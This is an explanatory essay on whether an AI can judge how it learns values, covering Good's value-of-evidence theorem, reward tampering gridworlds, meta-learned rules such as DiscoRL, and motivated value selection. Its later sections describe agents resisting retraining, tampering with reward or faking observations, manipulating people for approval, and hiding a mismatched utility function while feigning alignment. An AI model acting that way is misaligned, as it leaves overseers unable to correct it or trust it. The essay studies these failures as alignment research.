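# Can an AI judge the way it learns what is good?

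## What does it mean for an AI to judge the way it learns what is good?

Most artificial intelligence systems learn their behaviour by adjusting to data or experience until they do better by some measure. People usually choose this measure and keep it fixed. But nobody can write down in full what people want, so some research in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, studies systems that must learn the measure too. Such a system has a method for finding out what is good, and that method can be bad. For example, the system might rely on leading questions or draw firm conclusions from very little evidence. Could the system itself tell a good method from a bad one, and on what basis?

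### Reward, utility and policy

In this literature, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program or a robot vacuum cleaner. Its policy is the rule that determines its action in each situation. The rule may be a simple table or a long search through possible plans. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve by trial and error, the agent also receives a reward signal during training or operation. This is a number that the learning algorithm is designed to increase. If a vacuum cleaner gains one point for each gram of dust it collects and loses five for each collision, then over many runs its policy will change from hitting the table leg to steering round it.

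A utility function also consists of numbers, so it is easy to confuse with a reward signal. It ranks outcomes, and the agent uses the ranking to choose actions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Briggs (2014) defines the expected utility of an act as the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each outcome given the act. The formula is EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), where a is the act and o runs over the outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the act with the highest total.

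Reward reaches the agent through a channel, while a utility function applies to outcomes the agent predicts. If the vacuum cleaner's dust sensor jams at its highest reading, the agent keeps receiving high reward while the floor stays dirty. A utility function over clean floors assigns no value to that outcome. In symposium slides on what the reward function might correspond to in people, de Font Reaulx describes two conflicting demands on reward. It should be simple enough to provide update signals, and it should be something the agent is trying to achieve, but a signal can meet the first demand well and the second badly.

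An agent's learning process is the rule by which it changes its beliefs, or its view of what is good, in response to experience. In standard reinforcement learning, this rule cannot change how reward is calculated. The online notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explain that the agent must not be able to alter the reward calculation at will, because that calculation defines its task. The agent may know exactly how the calculation works, but the designers decide whether it is the right one.

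### What there is to learn

A household assistant can learn facts, such as where its owner keeps the flour. It can learn what is good, at least in her view, such as having bread rather than cake. It can also learn how far to trust its evidence about what she wants. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of a system that might discover that a person's feedback gets worse right before lunch. That discovery improves the way the system learns what is good.

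In practice, these kinds of learning overlap. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* describes a drone that delivers a sandwich to someone at home or at work. The drone is unsure which utility function is correct because that depends on where the customer is. It has a rule for updating on what it observes, and when it learns the customer's location (a fact), it uses this rule to determine which delivery to value. Now suppose the customer is at work but wants the sandwich left at home for her daughter. The drone learns her location correctly but values the wrong delivery because its rule is faulty, and more data about her location will never reveal the fault.

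To judge such a rule, an agent needs more than behaviour that responds to experience. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), by the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, distinguishes "learning" from "learning about". An adaptive system learns when its behaviour comes to fit its surroundings, whereas a scientist learns about something by revising her representation of it to match. A vacuum cleaner that has stopped running at night after many penalties has adapted, but it has no belief about values to examine. An assistant that assigns 80 per cent probability to "the owner values quiet above clean floors" does have such a belief, and it can examine whether the evidence for it was any good.

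A commenter on *We Don't Know Our Own Values* wondered whether the distinction is so sharp, since an observer might always be able to read some representation into what a learner has learned. That may be true, but to assess itself, an agent needs an interpretation that it can consult, not one that only the observer has.

People do seem to hold beliefs about their own values. Wentworth and Lorell point to ordinary remarks, such as when someone says that she thought she wanted a thing, tried it and found it dull, or that she now puts a long pursuit down to a social script. These are reports of a mistaken belief, where "I used to feel that urge and now I don't" would only report a change. (The two authors go on to treat reward as evidence about values, a proposal that belongs to a later stage of the argument.)

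Another commenter rejected the idea that people discover their values. On this view, someone who tries a dish and dislikes it has learned about the dish, and a teenager who drops a creed has changed, not found out what they valued all along. If that is right, there may be no hidden fact about values for a learning process to get right or wrong. The commenter was responding to an earlier exchange, in which a different reader had asked Wentworth whether desires converge on something called human values. Wentworth had answered that the essay claims only that human brains model the world as though values were there to be found, and that whether anything matches the model is a separate question. He had compared this to a reasoner convinced that it lives inside the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, while its input comes from a webcam. It would keep studying the simulation's moving patterns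 even though there were none. The essay's sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, accepts that values are in a sense fictional but holds that one can still learn about them, as readers learn about a character.

The dispute matters less for judging a learning process than it may seem. As a third commenter observed, people also have values about how their values change. Many would refuse mind control or a very potent drug, even if they knew they would rate the result highly afterwards, because they object to the process. So a way of arriving at values can be better or worse even if it doesn't uncover values that already existed.

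### Where the standard comes from

The agent has come to some view of what is good through a learning process, L. Now it considers whether L is a good process and whether to keep, repair or replace it. To decide, it needs a standard for judging learning processes, and that standard has to come from somewhere.

The designers may have supplied the standard in advance, in a form that nothing the agent learns can change. With this frozen standard, the agent can reach a definite verdict on L. But if the designers made a mistake in the standard, no experience will correct it, because the agent assesses every experience and every proposed correction by that same standard.

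The standard may instead come from L, so that the agent uses what it has learned about goodness through L to judge L itself. This standard changes as the agent learns. But the judgment is circular: if L has gone wrong, the standard it produced is probably wrong too, and L may look sound by that standard.

The remaining possibility is that the standard comes from some further process, M. The agent then needs another standard to judge whether M is a good process, and so on. This regress resembles the one in the old philosophical problem of how beliefs are justified.

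These three cases are the only possibilities, because the agent either learned the standard or did not, and if it did, it learned it through L or through something else. A standard that designers build in but leave open to revision is no exception, since whatever revises it will be L, M, or some mixture of the two. This does not prove that all three cases are fatal. A frozen standard might be harmless if it is modest enough, and some circles might be better than others.

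Engineers meet the regress when they try to specify values. *Learning Normativity* describes it as a series of levels. At the first level, designers write down the values directly. This fails because they do not know what to write, and because a system that optimises hard for an imperfect description tends to find cases where the description differs from what they intended. At the second, the machine learns values from people. The designers must then specify how it should learn, and an error there can lead to wireheading (getting high reward by taking control of the reward signal) or to manipulation of the people it learns from. At the third, the machine learns how to learn, which needs its own measure of success. Demski thinks each level gains something but leaves something new to specify.

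The same problem arises with supervision. Suppose a designer wants to correct how a system thinks as well as what it answers, and adds a second level that receives these corrections and adjusts the first. The second level also adapts, but nothing corrects it. Demski notes in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that adding a separate level is the easiest way to allow such corrections, so a designer who isn't looking for the problem is likely to create it.

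An AI seems able to learn facts without judging how it learns them. A prediction of rain can be checked against the next day's weather. A verdict about what is good can be checked only against more evidence that needs interpretation, such as a smile or a complaint, and how the world is does not by itself settle how it ought to be. In statistics, a gold standard is a measure treated as the truth for the purpose at hand. Demski argues that values have no gold standard, since teachers make mistakes, dictionaries have misprints, and reward signals can be corrupted. Still, the difference between facts and values here is one of degree. Demski grants that a Bayesian reasoner, who starts from prior probabilities and revises them as data come in, can in principle do without a gold standard if she has the right priors. Priors matter for learning facts too, but there, many checkable predictions usually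 make up for a poor start.

Human language is Demski's main reason for thinking that such learning is possible. Children learn correct usage from speech full of slips, from adults who cannot state most of the rules, and some end up better than their teachers. Rule books, collections of texts and speakers' judgement are all good evidence of correct usage, but none of them defines it, although speakers' judgement comes close. The example shows that people learn a norm without an authoritative statement of it, but not how they do it. They could rely in good part on inborn machinery that no child ever revises, which would be a frozen starting point after all.

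### The household assistant

A small example makes it possible to follow the problem with numbers. A household assistant does not know whether its owner cares more about goal A or goal B. It considers each equally likely. Its designers have fixed these scores:

| | A is what matters | B is what matters |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant pursues A | 10 | 0 |
| Assistant pursues B | 0 | 2 |

If the assistant has to act at once, pursuing A has an expected score of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 and pursuing B has an expected score of ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, so it pursues A. If it could first find out for certain which goal matters, it would score 10 in half the cases and 2 in the other half, for an average of 6. Perfect information would therefore raise its expected score by one point, before subtracting any points lost in getting it.

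To find out whether its owner cares about A or B, the assistant could ask an open question, watch the owner for a week, or say "You'd prefer A, wouldn't you?" to an owner who tends to agree out of politeness. The table gives scores for pursuing goals but not for methods of inquiry. The assistant might rank the methods using the designers' odds and scores. But someone decided that serving an owner who cares about A counts five times as much as serving one who cares about B, and calculations that take the scores as given can't show whether that was a misjudgement. Alternatively, the assistant could ask the leading question, conclude that A matters, and use that conclusion to judge the question. The question led it to pursue A, and pursuing A is worth 10, so it would judge the question to be a good one. It would have reached the same verdict if the owner had cared only about B. Or the assistant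 could consult a second program, which engineers have trained on many households to recognise leading questions, but then someone has to ask whether the people who labelled the training examples could recognise them.

### Retrained systems and their successors

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside, through a screen, and never has to think about the brain he plays with. Emmy is part of the world she acts in and is made of the same stuff, so she can alter herself. She therefore faces a problem that Alexei doesn't, which is how to be sure that she makes only changes that help and doesn't spoil her original goals. A system that its developers retrain is closer to Emmy in this respect, because training can change its view of what is good.

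The two authors treat this as the same problem as building a successor. An agent that designs a more capable replacement wants the replacement to serve its goals. They argue that, for an agent that is part of the world, a future self is just another part of that world, and there is no deep difference between building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals steady over time. In both cases, the present system has to assess a learning process whose results it cannot fully foresee. Accepting only successors that agree with it would make its present errors permanent, but accepting whatever a successor comes to believe would leave it no protection against a process that goes wrong. A language model that grades the answers on which another model trains already applies some standard to that model's learning. A flaw in the standard can pass into the new model, which may grade the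 one after it.

The successor has its own difficulty, which *Embedded Agency* illustrates with the task of helping a toddler. The toddler may want things that make no sense given a better understanding of the world, and a clever helper may notice that it can make the child appear to want almost anything by setting up its questions in the right way. An assistant far more capable than its owner is in much the same position when it asks her about A and B.

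## What can an agent with a fixed reward or utility function judge about its own learning?

An agent whose utility function never changes can still judge much of its own learning about facts. Suppose a prize worth 100 lies behind one of two doors, and the agent may open only one. It gives the left door a probability of 0.6, so opening that door has an expected value of 60. Before it chooses, it may read a sensor that points to one of the doors. The agent can use its own probabilities and utilities to decide whether to read a sensor, and which one if there are several, and these are decisions about how to learn.

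### The value of free evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved the general result: an agent that updates by Bayes' rule never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it acts. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose someone about to bet on a horse can work out its chances either from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it or from everything she knows about the race. Ayer was attacking the theory that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that theory both figures are correct, so Ayer asked why anyone would rather bet on the one based on more evidence.

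Good's answer was that acting on more evidence has an expected utility at least as high. Let the agent choose among acts A_j when it is unsure which hypothesis H_i is true, and let u_ij be the utility of act j if hypothesis i holds. An experiment has possible results E_k. Now define

v(j, k) = Σ_i P(H_i) × P(E_k | H_i) × u_ij.

The term v(j, k) is the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the experiment gives result k. An agent that acts without seeing the result adds up these parts for each act and picks the act with the highest total, which gives max_j Σ_k v(j, k). An agent that sees the result first picks the best act for each result, and adding up over the results gives Σ_k max_j v(j, k). This total can't be lower, because the second agent could ignore the result and choose the same act as the first.

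The two doors show the same thing in numbers. Compare a sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time with one that is right 60 per cent of the time:

| Sensor | Reading | v if it opens left | v if it opens right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | left | 54 | 4 |
| 90% accurate | right | 6 | 36 |
| 60% accurate | left | 36 | 16 |
| 60% accurate | right | 24 | 24 |

Without a sensor, the agent has to choose one column for both rows, and the better one, the left, adds up to 60 for either sensor. With the 90 per cent sensor, it can take the better entry in each row, 54 and 36, for a total of 90. With the 60 per cent sensor, the better entries are 36 and 24, which add up to 60 again. The agent can therefore rank these two ways of learning, since the more accurate sensor is worth 30 to it and the other is worth nothing.

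The weaker sensor has no value to the agent, even though it changes the agent's beliefs. A reading of "right" moves the probability of the left door from 0.6 to 0.5, but at 0.5 opening the left door is still as good as any other act. Torsell states that evidence brings a gain unless the same set of acts is best for every result. The tie in the last row shows that the exception is slightly wider, because evidence also brings no gain when at least one act is among the best for every result. A sensor that was right only 10 per cent of the time would be as useful as the 90 per cent one, because the agent could open the door it did not point to. The same calculation gives the household assistant's one-point gain from learning for certain whether its owner cares about A or B.

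One objection to Good was that his theorem is about gathering new evidence, while Ayer had asked about evidence the bettor already has. Good replied that such evidence is like a written record, and consulting the record is another observation. An artificial agent with a large store of past data is in the same position, since it can decide whether to make each search of the store.

### Whose expectation the theorem is about

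Several people reached the result before Good. Torsell lists an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a proof in L. J. Savage's 1954 book on statistics, and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Hosiasson gave two arguments about a series of bets. In one, she assumed that the bettor's probabilities match how often the events happen, and concluded that more evidence does not reduce actual winnings. In the other, she dropped that assumption and could show only that more evidence does not reduce expected winnings, calculated from the bettor's own probabilities.

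Good's theorem also concerns the agent's own expectation. Suppose the agent believes a sensor is right 90 per cent of the time, but it is right only 30 per cent of the time. The agent will expect to earn 90 by following the sensor but will earn 30 on average, half of what it would have earned by guessing. It can correct this mistake if it finds out each time where the prize was. After 20 rounds, it will have seen about 6 correct readings where it expected about 18. As long as it initially gave some probability to the sensor being bad, Bayes' rule will lead it to stop trusting the sensor.

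The proof also assumes that the agent will update by Bayes' rule and maximise expected utility, that gathering the evidence does not itself lower the agent's utility, and that the result does not change how good each act is in a given state of the world. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) relaxes one of these assumptions by extending the theorem to evidence that shifts the agent's probabilities without making anything certain.

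*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes cases where the remaining conditions fail. In one, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography does better not to look up who the villain is, because knowing would spoil the novel. Wheeler argues that in supposed exceptions to Good's principle, learning has a hidden drawback, and it plainly has one here. Another case is harder to explain that way. A reliable predictor has filled two boxes. If she predicted that the agent would look out of the window, she put one dollar in the black box and nothing in the white. Otherwise she put two dollars in the white box and nothing in the black. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, which is worth a dollar on average. If it does look, it becomes confident that she predicted this and takes the black box, which it had earlier valued at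 50 cents. The case assumes causal decision theory, on which an agent judges an act by what the act brings about. Looking costs nothing and doesn't change what is in the boxes, but it is evidence of what she predicted, and that evidence leads the agent to take the box it had considered worse.

So the theorem covers an agent that can observe the world without affecting what it cares about, as is usually the case when it reads a thermometer. It doesn't cover a household assistant whose questions change what its owner wants.

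### The utility function inside the ranking

The designers chose the 100 in the table. Suppose they were wrong, and the owner would pay 100 to avoid the "prize". By her values, an agent that guesses scores −60 and an agent with the 90 per cent sensor scores −90, so learning more accurately where the prize is makes the outcome worse for her. The agent would still rank the sensors the same way, because it uses the 100 to calculate the ranking and neither sensor can provide evidence about whether that number is right.

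The agent might even find the designers' notes and discover that someone left out a minus sign, so its utility function is not the one they intended. But the function scores prizes and gives no weight to what the designers meant, so this knowledge alone would not change which plan the agent ranks highest. It might also give the agent a reason to prevent a correction.

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik reach a similar view from moral philosophy. They treat the reward function of a reinforcement learning agent as its self-interest and ask which evaluative words then apply to the agent's behaviour. A policy can be good, right or fitting, but only because it maximises the reward. If designers want to call a policy morally good, Knoks and Slavkovik think the most natural course is to add a separate reward function for morality. An agent with both functions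 could notice that a policy scores well on one and badly on the other, but it could not learn from either whether the moral one is correct.

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) defines misalignment as the expected size of the difference between the agent's utility and the designer's utility, E[|u_human − u_agent|], over what actually happens when the agent acts. Computing this requires both utility functions, so an agent that has only its own can't do it. Even if the agent were given an estimate, it would have no reason to reduce the difference unless its own function rewarded doing so.

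### Tampering with the reward

Engineering can fix some failures of reward, such as the vacuum cleaner's jammed dust sensor. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task its designers had in mind. They ask when an agent gains by interfering with the process that produces the observed reward.

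The running example is a small grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. One switch determines whether each diamond in the goal area adds 1 to the observed reward or subtracts 1, and a second switch does the same for rocks. The agent flips a switch by standing on it. Both switches start out wrong, so rocks add reward and diamonds subtract it, but visiting the user's square corrects them. A standard reinforcement learning agent that plans optimally will set both switches to +1 and bring all the rocks and diamonds to the goal area. With one diamond and one rock there, it observes a reward of 2, while the intended reward is 0.

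Everitt and colleagues trace a remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who encountered the problem when designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes reward. His agents score every predicted future with the reward function they have when they choose. A standard agent choosing at time k tries to maximise Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world at a later time t and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that time. Schmidhuber's agent maximises Σ R(S_t; Θ_k) instead. Using Θ_k removes the gain from flipping a switch that alters the reward function, because the agent doesn't score futures with the altered function.

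The agent's behavior on the grid then depends on how it plans. If it foresees that a corrected function would lead it to act differently, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its function will stay the same, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds as intended. In the second case, the user corrected the function, and without that correction the agent would have continued to score diamonds at −1.

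An agent can also corrupt the information that goes into its reward function without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view. It then gets the highest observed reward by covering its view with them and walking to the goal area. One remedy is to score the whole history of actions and observations, a design that Daniel Dewey had called observation-utility maximisation. The history includes the agent's visit to the square where the fake diamonds come from, so a suitable function can exclude what the agent sees afterwards. Another remedy, which Everitt and colleagues take from Bill Hibbard, is to score the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds really are, since an agent that added the fake diamonds itself can still know that the goal area is empty.

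These designs work only if the scoring function interprets the history or the beliefs correctly, the observations at least sometimes reveal how the task is going, and the agent's reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. The last condition would fail if, for example, other agents could inspect the reward function and use it to decide whether to cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also grant that preventing tampering does not settle how to specify a good reward function.

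### What reward cannot rule out

An agent that learns from reward in effect considers hypotheses about what earns reward. Demski argues more broadly that reward feedback alone cannot rule out two of them: that high reward comes from taking control of the reward signal, and that it comes from manipulating the person who gives the reward.

For the vacuum cleaner, the hypotheses "clean floors earn points" and "a high reading on the dust sensor earns points, however it comes about" predict the same reward as long as the sensor works. Their predictions differ only when the machine can interfere with the sensor, and then the hypothesis about the reading is correct. A trainer who is watching might take points away for interfering. That would teach the machine that interference loses points while the trainer controls them, but a machine that had taken control of the points would no longer receive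 the penalty. Manipulation is similar, because the hypothesis "flattery earns points" is true if flattery makes the owner give more points.

This is why more data of the same kind doesn't help. The unwanted hypotheses are correct about reward. The mistake is in taking reward to be the thing worth having, and a trainer who can only send a number can't correct that mistake. Demski proposes letting people give feedback on the hypotheses themselves. His argument is about which hypotheses reward feedback can rule out. It doesn't show that every system trained on reward will try to seize the reward signal, since a system may never find that strategy or may settle on a different one during training.

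The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes asked Demski in reply whether observation-utility agents couldn't solve these problems, at least in principle. Such an agent applies its utility function to the outcomes it predicts, so if the function values clean floors, a plan to jam the dust sensor gets a low score. The work of Everitt and colleagues supports Byrnes by showing that changing what does the scoring can remove the incentive to tamper.

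Manipulation is harder to exclude. An agent whose function scores how much its owner approves will still favour flattery, because flattery produces approval. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more likes. If the function counts likes, an agent that uses it to evaluate predicted outcomes still has that incentive. The function would have to penalise likes won this way, and someone has to build that in. Designers who write the function by hand face the old problem of not knowing what to write. If they train it on reward, Demski's problem returns, because the training may produce a function that values the reward signal. So Byrnes's suggestion can protect a good utility function once the agent has one, but it doesn't help the agent tell whether its function is good.

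### Machines that improve their own learning rules

The agents described so far choose what evidence to gather, but the way they learn from it stays the same. In meta-learning, an outer procedure improves the rule that an inner learner uses to learn. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2020 paper, introduced a method for finding an entire rule, including what the learner should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. But when *Discovered Policy Optimisation* appeared, methods that started with very little built-in structure had not yet outperformed hand-made rules.

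Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025, *Nature*) reported a rule that did. Researchers normally write the loss function, a formula for the error that a learner tries to reduce. In the team's system, DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network fills this role. It takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets, and the agent's own network moves towards those targets. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the system can learn uses for them.

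The meta-network starts out random, so at first its updates don't help agents learn. It trains a large population of agents, each in its own game. The system then estimates how well the agents perform and calculates how to change each number in the meta-network so that they perform better. If θ stands for the numbers in an agent's network, η for those in the meta-network and J for the reward the agent earns, the meta-network changes θ to θ′, which depends on η, and the outer procedure moves η in the direction that increases J(θ′). When this phase ends, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

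Oh and colleagues found one rule, Disco57, by training on 57 Atari games, and tested it on two collections of games not used in its training. They then added those collections to the training set to find a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that the rules matched or outperformed the best existing ones on a number of benchmarks, and that performance improved as the training games became more numerous and varied. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), Disco57 outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on Atari. The discovered predictions also captured useful information, such as upcoming large rewards.

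According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), discovering the best Disco57 rule took about 34 billion steps of play, and discovering Disco103 took 2,048 specialised processor cores running for 60 hours. Gaspard also tested Disco103 on six human-designed tasks with much smaller agents and a short training budget. DQN, a well-known hand-designed algorithm, had the higher average score on four of them. Oh and colleagues developed the rule under very different conditions, so the result limits how widely the rule's advantage holds more than it contradicts their findings.

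DiscoRL learned much of what designers used to fix by hand, including the error that the agent reduces and part of what it predicts. But J stayed fixed: the system judged changes to the rule by the reward in each game, and nothing it discovered could alter that reward. This may do no harm in a video game, where the score is more or less the point of playing. If the reward were an owner's approval, the same procedure would favour rules that made agents better at winning her approval, whether by helping or flattering her.

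Gaspard's main experiment shows that a learning rule can get better at teaching agents to pursue a goal even when the goal is arbitrary. He used DiscoRL's procedure to train a new rule on sixteen games generated by random neural networks. Half of the reward in each game depended on copying a randomly drawn strategy, and the other half was a random score for the next state, so nobody had any reason to want what the games rewarded. On these games, agents trained by the new rule closed between 88 and 98 per cent of the average gap between random play and DQN, depending on the group of games. On each of the six human-designed tasks, the new rule's average score was higher than the untrained rule's but lower than DQN's. This was a single run, and the gains were uneven. In Space Invaders, two of the five agents did worse than agents usually did under the untrained rule.

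A score can also mislead about what an agent has learned. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used Disco103, a frozen learning rule, to train an agent beside a partner that was also learning. The pair's joint score in a short navigation task rose by 1.066. Luo and Li then tested trained and untrained versions of both agents in different pairings. The trained agent and untrained partner scored 0.119 lower than the two untrained agents. The joint gain had come from the partner's improvement and from habits that suited this particular pair. Luo and Li could see this because they chose to measure something besides the joint score, which the frozen rule could not choose to do.

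## Why can demanding a standard of goodness in advance freeze a system?

Requiring a system to have a sound standard of goodness before it learns anything can freeze it in three ways. One reason to make this demand is that a learning rule cannot choose the measure engineers use to improve it. But the system may then never start learning, or it may learn for a while and then resist correction. Its designers may also have left out the right answer, so that no amount of evidence leads to it.

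### A system that never starts

Suppose the household assistant must show that a step is good before taking it. Before it can ask its owner about A and B, it must show that asking is good. For this it needs a method of assessment, but using the method is also a step it must first justify, so it never gets to ask the owner anything.

Lewis Carroll described the same trap in logic in his 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts two premises: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He does not yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other, and he challenges Achilles to make him accept it by logic. Achilles asks him to grant that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise grants this, has Achilles write it down as a further premise, and asks why he must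 accept the conclusion now. Achilles needs another premise, that all the earlier ones together lead to the conclusion, and then another. When the narrator passes by some months later, they have reached a thousand and one.

The Tortoise never draws a conclusion, and no extra premise can make him do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Created Already in Motion* applies this to minds in general. A mind needs what he calls a dynamic, something it does rather than data it stores. He invents the word "fuzzle" for whatever a mind ought to do. A mind may believe that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle, but it will not move unless it already has a mechanism that turns fuzzle plans into action. Likewise, a proof that minds with such a mechanism are more fuzzle than minds without one would change a mind only if it already replaced its own code with code it believed to be more fuzzle.

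Removing a system's assumptions doesn't make it open-minded. Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that a mind stripped of every assumption would be a rock, which no argument could persuade. A system also needs values, because, as Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, an agent without them would have no motive to do anything, including learn.

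The starting point need not stay fixed. The assistant has to begin with a way of asking questions and weighing answers before it has justified that method, but it may later use the method to find the method's own faults. Yudkowsky allows for an AI that reviews its own code and hands it back to the programmers, although the mind doing the review would be the one they had built.

A system can also stall without a strict ban on unjustified steps. Demski argues in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that a system that is highly uncertain about how to learn can learn almost nothing at the levels below. Suppose the assistant thinks its owner is equally likely to care more about A or B, and asks her a hundred times which she prefers. It has two theories, which it considers equally likely. Either her answers match her real priorities nine times out of ten, or she is so keen to seem easy-going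 that they mislead nine times out of ten. She answers "A" ninety times. Her answers fit "she cares about A and answers reliably" exactly as well as "she cares about B and her answers mislead". The probability of A therefore stays at 50 per cent, and another thousand answers would not change it.

If the assistant instead begins 80 per cent confident that her answers are reliable, the same hundred answers raise the probability of A to about 80 per cent, but more answers of the same kind don't raise it further. To become more confident, the assistant would need another kind of evidence, such as how she reacts when it acts on an answer, and some initial view of what her reactions mean.

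### A system that refuses correction

Now suppose the assistant has become certain of A, but its owner actually cares about B, and the developers propose to retrain it. By A's measure, continuing to pursue A scores 10 and switching to B scores 0, so the assistant refuses. By B's measure, retraining would raise the score from 0 to 2, but an assistant that is certain of A gives that no weight.

The assistant doesn't need to be certain of A to keep its goal. If p is its probability for A, keeping the goal has an expected score of 10p and switching to B has an expected score of 2(1 − p), so switching has the higher expected score only if p is below 1/6. The assistant might take the developers' proposal as evidence about what its owner wants, which would lower p, but an agent that defers for this reason stops deferring once it has learned enough.

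Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently capable systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent evaluates the future with its present utility function, and a future self with other goals usually scores badly on it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books and adopts the goal of burning them at an arsonist's suggestion. After the change, it would work against everything it had wanted before. Agents can also resist smaller changes. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that resists learning to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

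Omohundro lists three exceptions in the talk. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding time during which the stored function is zero. The function might take up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. Or the agent might deter others from harming it by adding a taste for revenge, even revenge that leaves it worse off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds agents under pressure, such as a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In each case the agent changes its function because the change is better by the function it already has, never because that function is wrong.

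The argument applies only to an agent that foresees a change to its goals and plans around it. The rock-collecting agent of Everitt and colleagues had no reason to avoid correction when it planned as though its function would stay the same. Language models are not designed as utility maximisers, though some have acted to keep their values during training.

An agent that does plan around the change, and discovers that its designers left out a minus sign, may try to hide the mistake from them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that if an agent maximises U but its programmers meant it to maximise U*, it has a reason to make them think the two functions are the same. It might behave as U* would require until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. Penalties for deception do not remove this reason, and they give the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading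 people that the designers' definition of deception does not cover. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster because it burns bread.

### Motivated value selection

Even an agent that is still learning its values, and so has no final goal to defend, has to act on some values while it learns, and these can affect how it learns. Armstrong calls the result motivated value selection. An agent that learns from people's answers can choose whom to ask, ask when they are tired, or use a word that they understand differently. It can also choose its examples. People tend to react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person and to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that generalises from simple cases could ask about whichever case gets the answer that suits its current values.

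His main example comes from a comedy sketch. An agent is unsure whether cake or death is good and gives each a probability of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask for clarification before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because their expected value is ½ × 3 = 1.5 and the cake's is only ½ × 1 = 0.5.

Suppose the agent evaluates its future actions by its present values. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake a cake, worth 0.5 by its present odds. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 from causing three deaths without asking, so the agent prefers not to ask. This is a mistake, because after the answer it will know which act is good. If it evaluates each act by the values it will have then, asking is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, and it asks. The household assistant can make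 the same mistake. By its present odds, asking first is worth 3 and pursuing A at once is worth 5, but asking is really worth 6.

Fixing this leaves a subtler problem. Suppose the agent has worked out that if it asks, the answer will be "cake". It will then bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its odds stay even, and the three deaths are still worth 1.5 to it, so it prefers not to ask. If its options were instead three cakes or one death, it would be as eager to ask as it was to avoid asking, and would give up some utility for the answer.

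Armstrong proposes a condition to rule this out. Let P(C(u)) be the agent's probability that u is the correct utility function. For every action a, the probability it expects to have after taking a must equal the probability it has now:

E(P(C(u) | a)) = P(C(u)).

He calls this conservation of expected ethics. An agent that meets the condition can still learn. Its probability for cake may go from one half to 0 or 1, but before it learns the answer, its expected future probability must still be one half. If the agent foresees that the answer will be "cake", it must already believe that.

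The condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one option but only one of the other, and doesn't yet know which is which. It will find out before it acts and make three of the easy option, for an expected score of 1.5. Then a reliable source offers to tell it that the good option is the hard one. If it listens, it will make one of the hard option and score 1, so it would rather not listen. Yet cake and death are still equally likely to be good, as the condition requires. Armstrong therefore also requires the equation to hold given any fact h, such as "death is the easy option". He adds that it isn't clear how to build an agent that satisfies this stronger condition, and that the condition may be too strict to be useful.

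### An answer excluded at the outset

An agent that is open to all evidence can still fail to reach the right answer if it gave that answer a prior probability of zero. In its odds form, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how strongly each observation favours it. A hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a million starts at odds of 1 to 999,999. Six independent observations that each favour it ten to one multiply those odds by a million, making them almost even, and six more make them about a million to one in favour. A hypothesis with a prior of zero has odds of zero, which stay at zero after the same twelve observations.

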